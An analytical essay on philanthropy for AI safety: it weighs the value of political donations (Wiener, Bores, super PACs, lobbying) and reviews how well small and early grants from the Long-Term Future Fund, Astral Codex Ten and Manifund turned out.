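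Wiener's win matters most for donors who gave capped gifts. He won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, which is safe for Democrats, so the swing helped him less than it helped the others. When Wiener announced his run in October 2025, Neyman rated a gift to him about 75 percent as good as a first-day gift to Bores, mainly because Pelosi hadn't yet decided to retire. She announced her retirement about two weeks later.

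Neither Wiener's win nor Bores's loss is good evidence of whether donations work, and Wiener, a popular state senator, may well have won without them. But donors who gave to both men will see one of the country's two most experienced AI safety legislators go to Congress. Neyman had valued Bores partly because he might have been the only member to make AI safety a priority. With Wiener there, electing another such candidate may add a little less.

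### Capped, super PAC and lobbying gifts after the election

The case for political gifts making a difference is still strongest for capped gifts, but their advantage depends heavily on timing. Neyman's estimated cost of raising a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point quadrupled in six months, as millions of dollars came in from other people. The best gifts are likely to be in primaries, before super PACs get involved, to candidates who have local support and whose main rival cares much less about AI. Neyman expected an opportunity as good as giving to Bores to come up only once every couple of years.

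In Neyman's model, a super PAC dollar is worth about a quarter as much as an early campaign dollar. Early campaign dollars count for 2 to 2.5 times as much as late ones, so a super PAC dollar should be worth half as much as a late campaign dollar, or a little more. That isn't bad for someone who has already given $7,000 to every good candidate, but the safety side has already outspent its opponents, so another $10,000 adds very little. A new super PAC in a neglected race would be a better use of the money. One group backing Bores started with $50,000 from a single Anthropic employee.

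The case for funding lobbying has probably strengthened the most. In October 2025 Neyman thought that building relationships with sitting members of Congress was the second-best use of political money, and that giving to Bores was two or three times better. There are now dozens of new members whose views on AI may not be settled. Regulation will also need 60 votes in the Senate, and so some Republican support, as Leading the Future points out. Four of the five Republicans whom Gage lists as backed by Public First lost, so most of those Republican votes will have to come from members whom AI safety donors didn't help elect. A small 501(c)(4) with good Republican contacts looks like a better use of $10,000 this winter than another gift to a super PAC. Public First's own 501(c)(4) needs the money less, since Anthropic has given it $40 million.

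Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. The new money from Anthropic's staff will help less against it than you would expect from the totals, because money in donor-advised funds can't go to campaigns. A donor who hopes to back a candidate like Bores on the first day of a campaign will need to keep $7,000 outside a donor-advised fund.

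## How well small and early grants have been chosen

A $20,000 grant may produce a paper or a new organisation a year or two later, but most donors never check whether it did. To show that well-connected people choose small grants better than a large funder chooses its marginal ones, someone has to count the failures as well as the successes.

Few people have reviewed how well small and early grants were chosen. The best reviews cover early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, the grants Scott Alexander makes through his blog, and an experiment in which individuals put their own money into small projects. Fund managers, a well-known blogger or a regrantor chose the grants in all but that experiment, often with other people's money. Someone giving away their own savings usually sees fewer applications and gets less advice, so most of these results apply to them only indirectly.

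### Reviews that include the failures

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. He relied mainly on web searches and left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Astral Codex Ten has published two reports. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers Alexander's rounds of late 2021 and early 2024, which funded projects ranging from AI safety to fish welfare, and *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* covers the experiment with individuals' money. Manifund publishes an index of all its regrants but doesn't rate their outcomes.

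| Programme | Who chose | Size | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, November 2018 and April 2019 | The fund's managers | 23 grants, $803,650 | Sempere | 48% did as well as expected or better, 26% did worse, 26% unclear |
| Astral Codex Ten grants, 2021 and 2024 | Alexander, with advisers | 73 entries, about $3 million | Alexander, largely from grantees' reports | No overall rate; 17 sent no update, 2 returned the money |
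| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | Individual investors | 18 projects, $33,220 | Five judges | 3 made money for their investors, 15 lost money |
| Manifund regrants since 2023 | 22 regrantors | 331 grants, $5.1 million | Manifund, for selected grants only | No overall rate |

Sempere described his result as a 30 to 40 percent success rate. He found it disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. His own figures are a little higher, at 48 percent of the grants and 41 percent of the money. The six grants he couldn't assess averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest. The share of grants that succeeded is 48 percent if all six failed and 74 percent if all six worked. When he followed up on some grants with no visible results, he found that people had done work but hadn't published it or had put it somewhere obscure.

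Meeting expectations is also a fairly weak test. A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was rated above expectations. The average views on his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to work on the problem. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow counted as a success partly because the organiser reported that it was still running.

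Alexander has a similar problem with his own grants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* lists $10,000 for a campaign to bring approval voting to Seattle. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, and voters narrowly passed the rival. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call this a success. He also couldn't treat a missing reply as a failure, because many of his requests for updates went to spam folders and some of the people who didn't reply were visibly doing well. He found no trace of two projects.

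As a rough check, he valued the start-ups that came out of his grants at $50 million. An early investor might own 5 percent of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be start-ups, so if the other grants did equally well, they would be worth another $10 million. The total would be $12.5 million, against a cost of $3 million. But the $50 million comes from three companies at old valuations. The largest, the prediction market site Manifold, was valued at $22 million and has struggled to find revenue. Without it, the total falls to $7 million. The calculation also assumes that the charitable projects did as well as the start-ups, but a donor would want to know whether they did.

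The mini-grants are the closest test of how well individuals choose for themselves. Investors bought shares in projects related to forecasting. Six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and Alexander and Manifold's team bought the shares at the median estimate. On those estimates, 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. The exception was a set of classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor had bought the whole project for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they liked.

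In total, the investors got 64 to 94 cents of judged value for each dollar, depending on whether we count the higher offers. Without the Maryland classes, the lower figure drops to about 41 cents. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising prediction markets that the judges thought added little. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, and its founder later built it with his own money. He had priced it at $20,000 and the judges valued it at $6,000, so an investor would have lost money on it too.

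Austin Chen, who runs Manifund and was both an investor and a judge, wrote in *Austin's Scores* that he thought the investors had not been very good at picking the winners. He himself had thought the Base Rate Times looked like a scam.

The judges weren't very reliable either. One of them valued a project in India at $50,000, while the median was $1,000. Chen thought almost all the value lay in a student forecasting tournament, a betting tool and the Base Rate Times, a list that leaves out the Maryland classes, which had the highest median valuation. The investors also knew the organisers would spend at most $40,000, so some may have treated the money as a donation. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that individuals interested in a subject can easily spot its best small projects. According to *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund has since concluded that impact markets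 weren't worth the effort at this scale, partly because few people have an angel investor's judgement.

No one has scored a large funder's grants, or the applicants that the small funders rejected, in the same way. So we can't tell whether Sempere's 48 percent is better or worse than what Good Ventures would have achieved with its last $800,000.

### When a small funder came first

Manifund has published six entries on its best early regrants, out of 201 projects. It argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because this kind of giving relies on occasional large successes. That is true if those successes are worth more than everything else cost and wouldn't have happened without the early money.

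Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* makes its case mainly with Timaeus, which raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,200 from Manifund's regrantors. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving later committed to Resolution. That share is $32 million, or 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. By this reckoning, the regrants "grew" to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting had cost in total.

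The comparison with a start-up fails here because only the gain over Coefficient Giving's next-best grant counts. If each dollar to Resolution produces $1.20 of value and each dollar to that next-best grant produces $1, the gain on $32 million is $6.4 million. The regrants would then repay their cost if they raised Resolution's chance of getting the $32 million by about 2.2 percentage points, even if the first six months of research had been worth nothing.

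That is a low threshold, so the regrants may well have been excellent. But the 1.2 is an assumption, and Timaeus might have raised the money anyway. Its share of the credit for Resolution is also a guess. Coefficient Giving describes its grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and Manifund accepts that he may deserve much of the credit.

Becker's $7,200 for Rob Long is a better example of money that others probably wouldn't have given at the time, because Long hadn't yet asked for any. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With his reputation, Long might have found money later, but Becker knew that he was hesitating.

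ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, is another good example. It was part-time, with a budget of $35,000 a year, when Becker and Hubinger gave it about $37,000, its first outside funding. Becker thought philanthropists were avoiding it because China was politically awkward and they lacked expertise. It now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving and others.

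Some of the other successes depended less on a regrantor's skill at spotting new projects. Apollo Research had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before regrantors added $335,000. Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, which became the standard test in its subfield. But Richardson reports him as saying that this grant was similar to his later one for the Center for AI Safety's publication, so other donors can learn little from it about how well he judges projects he isn't involved in.

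Accounts of these successes can also become more flattering over time. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund says an $8,000 regrant for Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest". By Richardson's figures, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $5,000 of the $26,000. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who paid for the review, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

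### Early money that achieved little

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a small company to develop and market a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later there was no sign of the game. The grant's main assessor agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said most early projects of this kind fail. A colleague believed the company had worked the hours it had promised. The fund hadn't tied its payments to progress, though doing so might have saved some of the money.

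A finished game might have been hard to judge too. Two of the fund's grantmakers disagreed about the value of an earlier game in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. The game had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One grantmaker knew of nobody who had taken up AI safety because of it. The other had met several people who first came across safety ideas through the game, and guessed it would have been worth paying more than $100,000 for.

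Alexander regretted a grant for open-source vaccines. The group had made what he thought was a cool COVID vaccine but never overcame the regulatory and practical obstacles to using it. He thought he should have predicted this. More generally, when he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to results, his doubts had almost always been right.

None of these reviews identifies a grant that clearly did harm, but the reviewers mostly looked for output, which a harmful project can also produce. Richardson worried about a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI for a new test of advanced models, because AI companies can use hard tests to train more capable systems. The details were confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge the risk. Other grantmakers told Alexander about a lobbying group they had funded that looked excellent but might be doing net harm by taking attention away from better groups.

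### What a record of three gifts can prove

Suppose a fund makes 40 grants of $10,000 each. Two produce 20 times as much value per dollar as the large funder's next-best grant, and the other 38 produce half as much. The fund's average is then about 1.5 times the value per dollar of the large funder's next-best grant, and those two grants produce about two-thirds of the fund's total value.

Suppose that 100 donors each pick three of those 40 grants at random. The chance that a donor misses both hits is 38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38, or 85 percent. About 85 of the donors get 0.5 per dollar and seem to have wasted half their money. Nearly all of the other 15 get one hit and average 7 per dollar, so they look very good at choosing grants even though they chose at random like everyone else.

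A more skilled donor would be hard to recognise. If each of their gifts had a 10 percent chance of being a hit instead of 5 percent, they would still have a 73 percent chance of seeing no hits in three gifts. Three misses are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely from an ordinary donor as from a skilled one, and at least one hit is about 1.9 times as likely from a skilled donor as from an ordinary one. Telling the two apart with much confidence would take well over 100 gifts, or more than 30 years at three gifts a year.

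The limited evidence suggests that results are very uneven. By the judges' median estimates, one of the 18 mini-grants produced more than a third of the total value, and three companies account for nearly all the value of Alexander's start-ups. The real numbers could be less extreme. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* tells donors to expect little or no return from most of the new fund's grants.

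It is risky for donors to follow Manifund's suggestion to look for people whose past grants have had the best returns, because its regrantors have made only about 15 grants each on average. If one grant in 20 is a hit and all regrantors are equally skilled, someone with 15 grants has a 54 percent chance of at least one hit, so a famous success would be weak evidence that a regrantor is more skilled than the others.

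By the same arithmetic, donors who have had no success chose no worse than the fund. Before anyone knew the results, their three gifts were worth as much on average as the fund's 40.

### Which donors choose well

The reviews offer more evidence about which applicants do well than about which donors do. Sempere found that applicants who had already done similar work seemed to succeed significantly more often. Alexander was disappointed to find that people with recognised credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Applicants who wrote clearly and moved quickly also tended to do well. Neither man published figures for these comparisons, but a donor can check for all of these traits without knowing the applicant.

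However, other funders can check them too. One of Alexander's best results came from Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology that lets egg producers avoid killing male chicks. Its founder was a former Google engineer, and it already had funding from Open Philanthropy. Alexander thought it still needed more money, but in general a donor who backs only people like this will probably have more successes and make less difference to each.

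A few individual cases suggest that knowing the applicant helps a donor choose well. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland before funding Timaeus. Alexander's first grant for AI safety lobbying in Australia went to a veteran lobbyist who often commented on his blog. The resulting group, Good Ancestors, gave evidence to the Senate, and Alexander thinks its influence on the government goes a substantial way towards justifying the cost of all his grants. He was judging his own choice, though, and he warns that lobbyists are good at sounding successful.

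In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker writes that he had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking it for recommendations. Only the grant to Long, which he considered by far his best, came from something he already knew privately. He thought the value of his grants fell sharply after about the first $10,000, though the later ones were still worth making. Another regrantor replied that he could place more than $500,000 a year, but neither claim has been tested against results.

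The Transformative AI Fund says that most individuals would achieve more by giving through a fund, because people on their own tend to hear about the projects that least need their money. It also accepts that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than it does, which is more telling because the fund has an obvious interest in recommending funds.

There is weaker evidence that donors choose well when they work in a field but don't know the applicant. Chen had helped to build a prediction market company and still thought he had picked badly among forecasting projects. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists taste, hustle and a good supply of possible grants as qualities to look for, but this is the opinion of people who run a regranting programme.

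Nobody has compared the hours donors spend choosing grants with the results, so there is no evidence on whether spending more time leads to better choices. Becker estimated that his eight grants, worth about $51,000, would have taken him 59 hours if he hadn't also been doing the work for fun and practice. At $100 an hour, that adds about 12 percent to their cost. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports that include assessments of impact, starting before the end of 2026, but its grants will be too new to judge well for a year or two.
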